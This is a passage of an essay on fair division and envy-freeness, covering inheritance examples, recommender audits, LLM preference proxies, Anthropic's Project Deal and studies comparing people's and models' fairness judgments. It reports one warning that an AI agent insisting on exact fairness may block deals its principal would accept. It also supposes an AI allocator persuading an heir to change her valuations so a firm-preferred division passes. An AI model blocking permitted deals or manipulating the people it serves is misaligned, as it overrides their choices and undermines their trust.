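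Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable posts and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. The researchers used an invented person to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but what someone thinks a stranger should read may not be what she wants to read herself. They also excluded volunteers who showed no gap, so the study describes how people explain the gap but doesn't measure how common it is.

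Defining a true valuation as the one a person actually holds at the time assumes that she holds only one, but the guest at the party seems to hold two. If Ana spends her evenings looking at photographs of the car but says she would rather have the piano, the allocator has to decide whether to go by what she looks at or what she says, and observing more of her browsing won't settle that.

### Auditing a recommender for envy

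Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, propose envy-freeness as a test for recommenders. Let uₘ(n) be the average reward that user m would get from the recommendations the system makes for user n. The system is envy-free up to a tolerance ε if, for every pair of users,

uₘ(n) ≤ uₘ(m) + ε.

Unlike heirlooms, recommendations don't run out, because a website can show the same film to everybody. A system that gave each user her best possible recommendations would leave nobody envious. So if Ana would do better with Ben's recommendations, the system could already be giving her better ones.

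Old records can't settle whether she would, since they contain her reactions only to what the system chose to show her. The auditor has to try other people's recommendations on her:

1. The auditor picks a user to test and a sample of other users to compare her with.
2. At each step, it shows her either her usual recommendation or one that the system would have made for somebody else, and records her reaction. It returns to her usual recommendations often enough to keep her average reward above a set fraction of its normal level.
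3. It drops another user's recommendations from the comparison once it is confident that they are not better for her by more than ε.
4. It reports envy as soon as it is confident that somebody else's recommendations are better for her, and reports none when it has dropped them all.

Comparing every user with every other would take too long on a large platform. Do and colleagues therefore also offer a weaker certificate, under which at least 90% of users would prefer no more than 10% of other people's recommendations to their own. Issuing it with 95% confidence requires testing 41 users against 75 others each, however many users the platform has. The audit makes recommendations a little worse while it lasts if there is no envy, but can improve them if there is, because users see recommendations they like better.

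The researchers tested the method on data from the music site Last.fm and the film site MovieLens, but they filled in missing preferences with a statistical model, so the reactions were simulated. They also found that forcing a system to satisfy everyone equally created envy. On the Last.fm data, 61% of users would then have gained more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, if they had received somebody else's recommendations.

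The audit improves on old records, but its reward is still whatever reaction the platform measures. If that were time spent, the audit would count a reader with the plain feed in the table above as envying a reader with the harder-to-resist feed, because she would stay for 19 items on that feed instead of 10. But switching would cut the feed's value to her from 10 to 1.

A system can also pass the audit and still be unfair. In *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*, Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) imagine 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red. If everyone gets the same five blue items, nobody envies anybody, though the user who likes red has nothing she likes. Proportionality would rule this out in the division of an estate, but it has no obvious counterpart when a site can give the same item to everyone. Aird and colleagues conclude that envy is the wrong measure of fairness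 for personalised recommendations.

They support this with a second case, in which every user gets two items she likes and three she doesn't. All 100 users are equally well served, yet all are envious, because the blue users would prefer the red user's list and she would prefer theirs.

In this second case the envy test does detect a real fault, since the site could swap the two kinds of list and leave everybody better off. But a system can pass the test by serving everyone the same thing. Do and colleagues saw this in their simplest recommender, which showed every user the same popular items and produced no envy.

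Some later work again uses old records. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, calculated envy for seven recommenders on four sets of music, video and film data. They held back part of the records and counted a recommendation as good if it matched something the user had done in that part. This method doesn't burden users, but it doesn't count a film as a good recommendation if the user never came across it, even if she would have loved it.

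*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that between 39% and 91% of users, depending on the recommender and the data, would have gained more than 0.05 from somebody else's list. It also reports that users' largest possible gains never averaged more than 0.0052. Under the paper's definitions, these figures cannot both be right, because if 39% of users could gain more than 0.05, the average largest gain must be at least 0.39 × 0.05, or about 0.02. The researchers must have calculated at least one of the measures differently, so neither is a safe guide to how much envy there was.

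### One paragraph in place of three hundred answers

Conversation gives an allocator evidence of how a person values things they have never had the chance to click on. It can also reveal their reasons and conditions, such as wanting one course only if another is full.

Course Match, the Wharton School's method for assigning courses, gives students nearly equal budgets of pretend money and looks for prices at which the courses roughly fill. Students enter a value for each course and can adjust the values of pairs that go well or badly together. In a laboratory test, the economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler found that students made little use of these features and sometimes made mistakes.

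In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add one paragraph in the student's own words. She might write that she wants her classes close together to get a day off. A language model then acts as her *proxy* and answers about 300 questions on which of two schedules she would prefer. A second model combines these answers with her form to estimate what each possible schedule is worth to her.

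On average, students' schedules were worth 19.3% more to them than the ones the form alone would have given them. In an earlier version, students answered 20 such questions themselves and gained 14.2%. But 26% of students ended up with a worse schedule than their own form would have given them.

The proxies chose the right schedule 72–75% of the time. If a proxy's mistakes are random and it is right more than half the time, the student's true valuation provably remains the best fit to its answers. But simulated proxies that were right 60% of the time improved schedules by only 4%, and at 55% students did 14% worse than with the form alone. Real mistakes may also follow a pattern. A proxy that wrongly concludes that a student likes mornings will get every question about mornings wrong in the same direction.

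The students in these tests were simulated. A simulator generated their valuations and copied the mistakes that real students had made on the form, and a language model wrote their paragraphs. The researchers also gave every course unlimited places, so the students never competed for them. The experiment therefore tests how well the system learns what people want, but not whether the resulting division would be fair.

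Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested proxies in auctions of six items, such as donated electronics or jars of jam. The auctioneer proposes a division of the items with prices, asks each proxy whether its bidder is satisfied, and tries again until everyone is. They counted how many exchanges a proxy needed with its bidder before the auction reached 75% of the greatest possible total value.

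| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Standard method, which asks for exact values | 10 |
| Language model that also guesses the values of combinations it has not asked about | 4 |
| The same, after one open question | 2 |

These 27 bidders, in groups of three, were also simulated. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the bidders and their proxies, which may have made the bidders unusually easy to understand. The researchers checked that another company's model would infer similar values from the same descriptions, but agreement between two models does not show that either would understand a real person. They did not test real people or bidders who mislead their proxies, and leave both to future work.

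The proxies also reduce every guessed value by a quarter to avoid bidding too much. That is sensible in an auction but would be risky in an envy test. Suppose Ana has told her proxy that her own share is worth 45 to her, and the proxy correctly guesses that Ben's is worth 55 to her. After the reduction, Ben's share counts as only 41.25, so the test would miss her envy.

Both studies mostly used small models from 2024, so their accuracy figures are probably out of date. Soumalias and colleagues got above 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o1 in a pilot, which they stopped because of its cost. Better models would still have to guess what a person leaves out of her paragraph.

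### Agents that make the deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and no human could step in or approve a deal. In the market whose deals people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

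Anthropic ran three more markets alongside it for comparison. In two of the four, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

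People took part in about five deals on average, so at roughly $2.50 a deal the weaker model would have cost its user about $13. Equal budgets prevent envy in Dworkin's auction only because everyone faces the same prices, and here people with equal budgets faced different prices. People who told their agents to bargain hard got no significant advantage once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices.

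Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. But $38 can seem a fair price for a broken bicycle to someone who doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. Ratings of 1 and 7 also average 4, so an average near 4 does not by itself show that people thought the deals were fair.

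Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to establish that. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference, but we would also expect this split if about a fifth of people noticed the difference and the rest ranked the two results at random.

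Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot. The 69 participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered, and only 61 of them started the survey and 52 finished it. The price comparisons cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding good opportunities.

### The second snowboard

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic remarks that a person probably wouldn't have bought the duplicate, but that it was uncanny to see Claude model someone's preferences so accurately.

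It was an accurate model of his taste, but what he would gain from a purchase also depends on what he has. If S is everything he owns, a new item g adds

v(S and g together) − v(S)

to the value of his possessions. The first snowboard may have added a great deal and the second almost nothing. Past choices are good evidence of taste, but they can be evidence against a present want, because people stop needing things once they have them.

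The same mistake could undermine an envy-free division. Suppose a system infers from Ana's years of playing that the piano is worth 40 to her, and gives her the piano and the painting. By its figures, her share is worth 60 to her and Ben's is worth 40. But she already has a piano at home, so a second one is worth only 5 to her. Her share is therefore worth 25 to her, and she envies Ben. The system could have found out about the piano at home by asking her, but not from her playing.

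### What people lose when nobody asks them

The snowboard's owner lost the chance to correct a mistake, and people who are never asked may also lose the chance to form a view. Ana may not have thought about the painting since childhood, and may have no settled value for it until she has to weigh it against the tools. If so, there is no true figure that an inferred 15 points could be close to. Kim and colleagues' participants did this kind of weighing when they built their feeds, trading accuracy and variety against what would hold the reader's interest.

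Ana can also lose the chance to refuse. Even if a system correctly predicts that she would accept the piano and the painting, she hasn't agreed to take them. She may want to wait, keep her grandfather's tools out of the division, or have a cousin divide things instead of an AI. Enoch's point about sovereignty applies even when the system's figures are perfect.

When an allocator finds an envy-free division from people's reports, Ana can guarantee that she envies no one by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. If the allocator infers her valuation instead, she also loses this formal guarantee, and her protection from envy depends on the accuracy of a system she does not control.

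Asking people for their valuations can take a lot of their time and effort, though. Even if valuations are additive, a hundred items require a hundred numbers. If items affect one another's value, six items make 64 possible bundles. Huang and colleagues collected values for all 64 from each simulated bidder, but few real people would answer that many questions. Kim and colleagues likewise note that it isn't feasible to ask people about every post they see. Tired or confused people give bad answers, as the students using Course Match did, and those with the least time may give the worst. Some people would also rather delegate. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

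### Asking less, but at the right moment

One remedy is to show people their inferred valuations and let them make corrections. In the first example of an AI dividing the inheritance, the system valued the piano at 55 out of 100 for Ana when its true value to her was 40. She may not notice that 55 is wrong, and people often leave a form as they find it. If the system instead showed her the sentence "You want the piano more than everything else put together", which is what 55 implies, she would know at once that it was false.

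The allocator could instead show her the proposed division and ask whether she would rather have anyone else's share. With n people, each person answers only n − 1 such questions, however many items there are, and nobody has to assign numerical values. Ana would say that she prefers Ben's three items to the piano. Her answer tests envy-freeness directly, but it does not show which division would be better. Anyone who expects a complaint to bring a larger share also has a reason to complain falsely.

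For agents that make deals, the obvious remedy is to ask both sides for approval. If both sides had been asked to approve each of the 186 deals in Project Deal, each person would have had about five decisions to make, and the snowboard's owner would presumably have turned his deal down. Approval would have helped the bicycle's seller less, because the seller had no way of knowing about the $65. Giving everyone an equally strong agent would have helped that seller more, without anyone having to answer questions.

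These remedies work best together with inference. In Huang and colleagues' auctions, one open question at the start halved the number of exchanges a proxy needed. An allocator could begin the same way, estimate the rest, and save its remaining questions for the values that could change the result. For Ana, that is the value of the piano, because a division that gives her only the piano is envy-free for her exactly when she values it at 50 points or more. She should then see the proposed division before it takes effect. Neither the simulated studies nor Project Deal tested whether people catch errors at that stage, and if people approve whatever the system proposes, their approval adds little to its estimate.

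## Whether fairness should be judged by own valuations alone

Suppose an AI system learned Ana's valuation perfectly and she approved the division it proposed. The division would be fair by her own valuation, but someone could still object that her family taught her not to want the car, that her share would sell for much less than Ben's, or that she has no other way to get to work. Each objection judges her share by something other than what she now values.

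### The case for own valuations

Ana will live with her share, and she usually knows better than an allocator what she would do with a piano. But the case for using her valuation doesn't depend on her knowing best. If the allocator replaced her figures with better ones, it would be settling a question between her and Ben without giving her a say in her side of it.

Judging fairness by people's own valuations also lets the allocator answer their complaints. If Ana says that Ben did better in an envy-free division, the allocator can offer her his share, and she will turn it down. If the allocator instead told her that her share is worth £5,000 or covers her basic needs, she could answer that she never wanted those things.

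Ana can check the result herself if she can see what everyone received. She doesn't need Ben's figures, an appraiser's report or the allocator's program. If the allocator uses someone else's figures, she has to trust whoever produced them and may be unable to notice a mistake.

If fairness is judged by own valuations alone, the allocator also doesn't have to compare one person's welfare with another's. Aird and colleagues count this as a strength of envy-freeness, even though they reject envy-freeness for recommender systems. Such comparisons are hard to make, and they give people a reason to understate their enjoyment. If an allocator tried to make Ana and Ben equally happy, each could get more by claiming to enjoy everything less.

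Finally, every alternative needs somebody to decide what is good for people or what things are worth, and Ana and Ben may disagree with that decision and with each other about it. A defender of own valuations can add that most of the defects in earlier sections call for a better version of a person's own valuation, not for judging the person's share by someone else's values. The allocator can tell Ben about the artist, ask Ana instead of guessing, and stop trying to persuade her.

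### The same numbers as needs, tastes and beliefs

The defence assumes that a valuation deserves the same treatment whatever it is based on. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested whether people agree. They wrote versions of one division problem that differed only in what the numbers stood for. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged 18 to 23, who answered the problem at the end of their entrance examination. Each saw only one version and had five minutes to choose the most just of five divisions.

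The problem is to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who cannot trade afterwards. For x grapefruit and y avocados, the valuations are always

v(Jones) = 100x and v(Smith) = 50x + 50y.

In the needs version, the numbers are the milligrams of a vitamin that doctors say each man's body gets from a fruit. In the tastes version, they are the most each man would pay, in cents per pound. In the beliefs version, they are the milligrams of the vitamin that each man thinks a fruit contains, and nobody knows the true amount.

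| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2% | 35% | 7% |

The versions had 163, 122 and 145 respondents, and the differences between their answers are far too large to be due to chance. Yet all five divisions are envy-free and proportional in every version, since Jones never has fewer grapefruit than Smith, and Smith never has fewer fruits than Jones. The envy test therefore does not distinguish needs from tastes.

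Envy-freeness matches the responses less well when Smith's figure falls from 50 to 20 per fruit. The change doesn't affect which divisions are envy-free, because all of Smith's values shrink in the same proportion. But in the needs version, 82% of 146 respondents gave Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each man got 400 milligrams. This was the only division on the list that left anyone envious, since Jones would rather have had Smith's 8 grapefruit. It also gave him a third of what he valued, less than the half that proportionality requires. In the tastes version with the same figures, only 6% of 102 respondents chose that division, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

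People seem willing to let someone fall below his fair share, by his own valuation, to meet another person's need, but not to satisfy another person's taste. Even for need, their willingness has a limit. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, giving Smith and Jones equal intakes meant leaving Jones just 2 grapefruit. Of 52 respondents, 38% still chose that division, while 27% split the grapefruit equally and gave Smith all the avocados.

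The results for tastes fit quite well with judging fairness by own valuations alone. In the version where Smith would pay 20 cents, 94% of respondents chose a division that left nobody envious, although four of the five options had that property. The results for needs are harder to accommodate, because an allocator could take account of needs only by asking why Smith's numbers are what they are, and those reasons play no part in the envy test.

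It can be hard to tell whether a valuation reflects a need, a taste or a belief. Yaari and Bar-Hillel cite Dworkin's example of a sculptor who works in expensive materials, which could count as a need, a taste or a condition of his productivity. They also recast the beliefs version of their own example, in which Jones and Smith disagree about how much of a vitamin each fruit contains, as one about tastes. If both men would pay a cent per milligram of the vitamin, Jones will pay a dollar for a grapefruit and Smith 50 cents, just as in the tastes version, so an allocator who saw only what they were willing to pay could not tell the two versions apart.

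The beliefs version also raises a question of paternalism, because an allocator who insisted on an equal split would impose a division that neither man wants. A third of respondents split everything equally, perhaps reasoning that what the fruits contain doesn't depend on who eats them. But both men would prefer the division that gives Jones 9 grapefruit and no avocados and Smith the rest. By their own beliefs, it would raise Jones from 600 milligrams to 900 and Smith from 600 to 750.

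Jones believes the change would cut Smith's intake from 600 to 300, and Smith believes it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the reply that, if both are moral people, each should refuse a change he thinks harms the other. But they doubt that Jones has a duty to protect Smith from opinions Smith holds sincerely. The change also fails the no-betting test that Gilboa and colleagues proposed. Jones gains only if a grapefruit contains more than twice as much of the vitamin as an avocado, and Smith gains only if it contains less than twice as much, so no shared belief could make both want the change.

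These were hypothetical choices from a short list, and the examination setting may have led applicants to look for a correct answer. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the same questions to lecture audiences, most of them trained in economics, and usually got similar results. Yaari and Bar-Hillel do not claim that people would divide real goods in this way.

### No envy and nothing of value

In the fruit problem, the envy test accepted divisions that most people rejected. In the earlier example of 99 blue users and one red user, it accepted a list that was worthless to the red user. The table compares that list with two others that the site could send. A list's value to a user is the number of items in it that the user likes.

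| What the site sends | Value to each blue user | Value to the red user | Total value | Who is envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five blue items to everyone | 5 | 0 | 495 | Nobody |
| Four blue items and one red to everyone | 4 | 1 | 397 | Nobody |
| Five items of each user's own colour | 5 | 5 | 500 | Nobody |

The first two lists come from Aird and colleagues. A site that chose between them by least envy, breaking ties by higher total value, would pick the one that is useless to the red user.

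Aird and colleagues compare the groups instead. With the first list, every recommendation suits the blue users and none suits the red user, a gap of 1. With the second, the gap is 3/5, so they judge that list fairer, although its total is 98 lower.

The red user could complain without comparing herself with anybody, because by her own valuation the site sent her a list worth 0 when it could have sent her one worth 5. A rule that everyone must get at least, say, half the value of the best list available to them would reject both shared lists using only own valuations. The example therefore counts against envy-freeness as a sufficient test, but not against judging a share by what its owner values.

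### Equal satisfaction against envy-freeness

Most respondents who met Smith's need did so by giving both men the same amount of the vitamin. In fair division, a division is *equitable* if everyone places the same value on their own share. Equitability differs from envy-freeness because it compares the value Jones places on his share with the value Smith places on his.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) compared how much weight people and AI models give to the two standards. They took ten problems, along with people's answers, from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, and put each problem 100 times to four models from 2024. In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money.

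| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose A gets the first good, B the second and C the third. The two standards then differ only over who gets the 5 units of money. If B gets the money, all three have shares worth 45 to them, but C envies A, whose good is worth 50 to C. If C gets it, nobody envies anyone, but the shares of A, B and C are worth 45, 40 and 50 to their owners.

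| Who answered | Equal satisfaction, with one person envious | No envy, with unequal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% |

People preferred equal satisfaction by more than four to one here, but less clearly elsewhere. Across all ten problems, 12.4% of their answers met only the standard of perfect equality, and 9.9% met only envy-freeness. If we include divisions that also met other standards, 43.8% of people's answers were envy-free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 51.1%, was the only model that chose envy-free divisions more often than people did.

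The models' answers probably reflect their abilities as well as their values. According to Hosseini and Khanna, the models describe handing out goods one by one to whoever values them highly, which rarely leads to an equal result. When the models could pick from a menu of finished divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. A newer model that can work out the equal division might therefore propose it more often.

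People do not always favour equal satisfaction, either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote another fruit problem about needs, in which Jones needed some avocado to make use of his grapefruit and Smith could use only avocados. It offered the two men the same combinations of benefit as the original, but 82% chose equal benefit in the original and only 37% did in the new one. Another 38% preferred to split the avocados equally and give Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith could not use, so that Jones got a benefit of 1,200 and Smith 600. So the goods themselves mattered, as well as how satisfied each man ended up.

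Equal satisfaction was easy to judge in these studies because the researchers supplied figures on a common scale. Ana's and Ben's points are not on a common scale, so to equalise their satisfaction, an allocator would first have to find out how much each cares about the inheritance as a whole.

### Judging one's own share

The questionnaire asked people to divide goods among others, while *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people and newer models judge their own share. It used 1,500 judgments from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten treasures. The models got the same questions in the same order. The study compared envy-freeness and proportionality with weaker guarantees such as EF1 and the maximin share, but did not test equal satisfaction.

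Participants who saw the whole division and their own values for it called their share acceptable, or kept it when they could swap, in 58% of cases. The figure fell to 47% when they also saw how much the other recipients valued their own shares and the participant's. A person who judged only by her own valuation would ignore this extra information. Some participants may have cared how well the others had done, but in the swap questions they could also use the information to see who would gain from an exchange.

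The wording of the question made a larger difference. People said yes 73% of the time when asked whether their share was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when asked whether to keep it or swap it. Many shares must therefore have been acceptable to people who would have preferred someone else's. Envy-freeness is a stricter standard than people usually apply when deciding whether to accept a share.

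The models ranked the guarantees in much the same order as people, but most accepted envy-free shares more often than people did and shares with weaker guarantees less often. People accepted shares with a weaker guarantee about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, called its share acceptable 30% of the time and kept it 26% of the time. Across the seven main models, 55% to 67% of answers matched those of the person who received the same question.

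When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial number of people also made swaps that lost them value and benefited another pirate, which most of the models never did. Some of those people may have misread the figures. Others may have been generous, which a valuation of one's own bundle doesn't capture.

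Han and colleagues warn that an agent that insists on exact fairness may block a deal that the person it represents would have accepted, because exact fairness is often impossible when goods can't be divided. A model that applied one strict rule to everybody would also misrepresent people most in the cases where they disagree with one another. An AI system that judges fairness on Ana's behalf has to know not just her valuation but also how she compares shares and how much inequality she will accept.

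### A second test by market price

Testing a division by market prices as well as by people's own valuations can limit the effect of a distorted valuation. Courts and families do something similar when they divide an estate into portions of equal appraised value. In *Fair Division with Market Values*, Barman, Ebadian and colleagues (2024) ask when a division can be both fair by each person's own valuation and nearly equal by price.

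Suppose that the car would sell for £8,000, the painting for £3,000, the piano for £2,000 and the tools for £1,000. A division passes the basic price test if it is EF1 with prices in place of valuations, meaning that the poorer share is worth at least as much as the richer share once some item is removed from the richer share. The strict version requires this to hold for all prices that put the items in the same order. For two people, this means pairing the most expensive item with the second most expensive, the third with the fourth, and so on, and giving each person one item from every pair. The division then still passes if an appraiser gets the prices wrong but the order right.

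| Ana's share | Price of her share | Price of Ben's share | Basic price test | Strict price test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and painting | £5,000 | £9,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Piano and car | £10,000 | £4,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Car and painting | £11,000 | £3,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Piano only | £2,000 | £12,000 | Fails | Fails |
| Tools only | £1,000 | £13,000 | Fails | Fails |

The top three rows are the divisions that are envy-free by the heirs' own valuations. The bottom two are those the AI system could pass off as envy-free by persuading Ana to move 10 or 40 points. Persuading Ana doesn't change the price of a piano, so both fail the price test.

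Barman and colleagues prove that some division always passes the strict price test and is also EF1 by everyone's own additive valuation, for any number of people, and that an allocator can find it quickly. For two people and up to six items, a division can even meet the strict standard on both sides. Their method resembles divide-and-choose, and it works as follows for the heirlooms:

1. The allocator pairs the items by price: the car with the painting, and the piano with the tools.
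2. It pairs them by Ana's ranking: the piano with the car, and the painting with the tools.
3. It makes two piles that split every one of these pairs. If the piano goes in one pile, the tools must go in the other. The painting must then join the piano, and the car must join the tools.
4. Ben chooses a pile. He takes the car and the tools, worth 65 to him, and Ana keeps the piano and the painting, worth 60 to her.

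Barman and colleagues give a case with two people and seven items in which no division meets the strict standard both by price and by own valuations.

Stronger guarantees conflict with prices even in small cases. Suppose two heirs divide two gold coins of equal price and a grandfather's watch that nobody would buy. Each heir values the watch as much as both coins together. The price test requires one coin each, so the heir without the watch gets only one coin, which is half of her maximin share. Without the test, one heir could get the watch and the other both coins, and neither would envy the other. Barman and colleagues show that with n people under the price test, the guaranteed fraction of the maximin share can fall to 1/n.

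The strict test can also rule out every division that the heirs could not improve on by their own valuations. The basic test always allows at least one such division if everyone attaches some value to every item. Barman and colleagues leave open whether such a division can always be EF1 by own valuations too.

The price test allows large gaps when one item is worth much more than the rest. If the painting turns out to be by a sought-after artist and would fetch £20,000, Ana's piano and painting are worth £22,000 and Ben's car and tools £9,000. The division still passes even the strict test, because that test sets the painting aside. A payment from Ana to Ben would close the gap if she had the money. A useful side effect of the test is that somebody appraises the painting, so Ben may learn who painted it.

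Prices are also a poor measure of what someone loses. If Ana cares most about her grandfather's letters, which have no price, an equal division by price ignores them. Barman and colleagues add that people may not agree on the fair price, so they treat price as a second test alongside own valuations.

### A guaranteed minimum

Prices don't measure need, which strongly influenced the judgments of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents. An allocator could set aside a minimum for everyone before it considers what they want. Rawls proposed measuring people's positions by *primary goods*, the things he thought anyone needs whatever their plans, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, and he and Nussbaum proposed looking at *capabilities*, what a person is actually able to do and be.

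If Ana and Ben have the same income, they may be equally well off in primary goods. But Ana lives miles from the nearest bus and can't get to work without a car, while Ben lives near his workshop and needs the tools to earn his living. On the capability view, the car should go to Ana and the tools to Ben. Of the three envy-free divisions, this rules out only the one that is best for Ben, in which Ana gets the piano and the painting.

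The allocator then has to decide whether the car counts towards Ana's share. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, considers a rule that meets everybody's subsistence needs first and divides the remainder equally. If we set aside the car as Ana's need and the tools as Ben's, the piano and the painting remain, and if one heir gets both, the other will envy that part of the division. Giving Ana the piano and Ben the painting leaves Ben slightly envious over the remainder, because he values the piano at 20 and the painting at 15. But if we count all four items, he values his share at 55 and hers at 45, so he doesn't envy her. Which answer is right depends on whether the items that meet the heirs' needs count towards their shares or are owed to them before the estate is divided.

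Minimums protect people whose wants have adapted, since a rule that everyone must be able to get to work doesn't depend on Ana wanting a car. But it is unclear what should happen if she turns the car down. If she can swap it for the painting, she may do so because she was brought up to think that cars are for men, and the minimum will have changed nothing. If she can't, the allocator is overriding her, which Enoch warns against in his argument about sovereignty. Supporters of capabilities usually answer that people should have the ability and be free not to use it. This works for a vote or a school place, which stays available to someone who declines it once, but Ana can't get the car back after Ben has sold it.

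An estate may also be too small to meet everyone's needs, or may contain nothing that would help. People can disagree about what belongs on the list of needs, and whoever writes it can favour particular ways of life. A shorter list overrides people's judgments less but also protects them less.

### Better information and earlier valuations

The remaining alternatives still judge Ana's share by her own valuation, but not necessarily her current one. An allocator can use the valuation she would have if she knew the relevant facts, or the one she recorded before the allocator could influence her.

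Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested the choice between actual and corrected beliefs with a story about an inheritance. Jacob leaves exactly $1,000 to his sons Reuben and Simeon, and his friend Laban decides how to divide it. Reuben is convinced the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is convinced it is worth $800. The brothers don't speak, so neither will learn what the other got. If Laban gives Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, each believes he has received exactly half. If he gives them $500 each, Reuben believes he has received only five twelfths.

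Of 62 respondents, 52% chose the equal split and 48% chose the unequal split, which matched the brothers' beliefs. Judging fairness by own valuations alone favours the unequal split, which is proportional by both brothers' beliefs but costs Simeon $100 because he underestimates the estate. This standard would also give any heir a reason to pretend to think the estate is large. Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest calling the equal split "justice done" and the unequal split "justice seen".

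Laban might avoid the choice by showing the brothers the accounts. But if Reuben thinks the accounts are false, Laban still has to choose between the facts and Reuben's belief. For a bank balance, there is more reason to use the facts, because Reuben cares about the money and is wrong about how much there is. The painting is a harder case, because Ben's valuation is partly a matter of taste.

Recording Ana's valuation beforehand protects it from the influence of an allocator that talks to her, but she has to provide the valuation herself. If the AI system guessed it from her messages, the record preserves the system's errors.

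An allocator that uses only an early record of Ana's valuation ignores everything she learns later, as the initial reward does in Carroll and colleagues' models. It can instead require a division to be envy-free by both the recorded valuation and the current one. Persuasion then cannot make a new division acceptable, because every acceptable division must also be envy-free by the record. But persuasion can still rule out divisions that the allocator dislikes. If the firm wanted Ana not to have the piano, it could talk her into valuing the piano less until only a division giving her the car and the painting met both tests.

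Some divisions pass several tests. Giving Ana the piano and the car, and Ben the painting and the tools, is envy-free by their current valuations and by the valuations they would have if they knew about the artist. It also passes both price tests, and it gives Ana transport and Ben the tools of his trade. But Ben's share is worth 55 to him instead of 65, and it would sell for only £4,000 of the estate's £14,000. Each additional test protects somebody, but here Ben bears most of the loss that results.

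The table lists alternative standards for each of the five ways a valuation can go wrong. The allocator applies each standard alongside a test based on people's own valuations, except where the standard corrects the valuation itself.

| | Second test by market price | Guaranteed minimum | Corrected for information | Recorded before influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False** | Limits what a lie can gain, since prices don't depend on reports | Protects others' essentials, but people can fake needs | No help | Little help, since people can lie in the record |
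| **Mistaken** | Helps if the price reflects the facts, but can leave a gap of one valuable item | Protects essentials whatever people believe | Repairs the error if the facts are known | No help, and can preserve the mistake |
| **Adapted** | Limits the gap in price, but not the loss of one item | Protects essentials if people don't give them up | Helps only if the adaptation rests on a false belief | No help, since upbringing comes before the record |
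| **Influenced** | Rejects the most lopsided divisions | Protects essentials | Corrects false claims, but not selective true ones | Repairs influence that comes after the record |
| **Inferred** | Catches large errors without knowing what people want | Protects essentials if the allocator judges needs correctly | No help, and adds another estimate | Repairs the error if people wrote the record themselves |
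| **What it costs** | An appraisal, and some divisions that people would prefer | Less choice, and disputes over what is essential | Time to inform people, or the risk of overriding their tastes | Later learning counts for less |
| **Who must be trusted** | The appraiser | Whoever lists the essentials and judges who lacks them | Whoever decides what the facts are | Whoever takes the record and keeps it |
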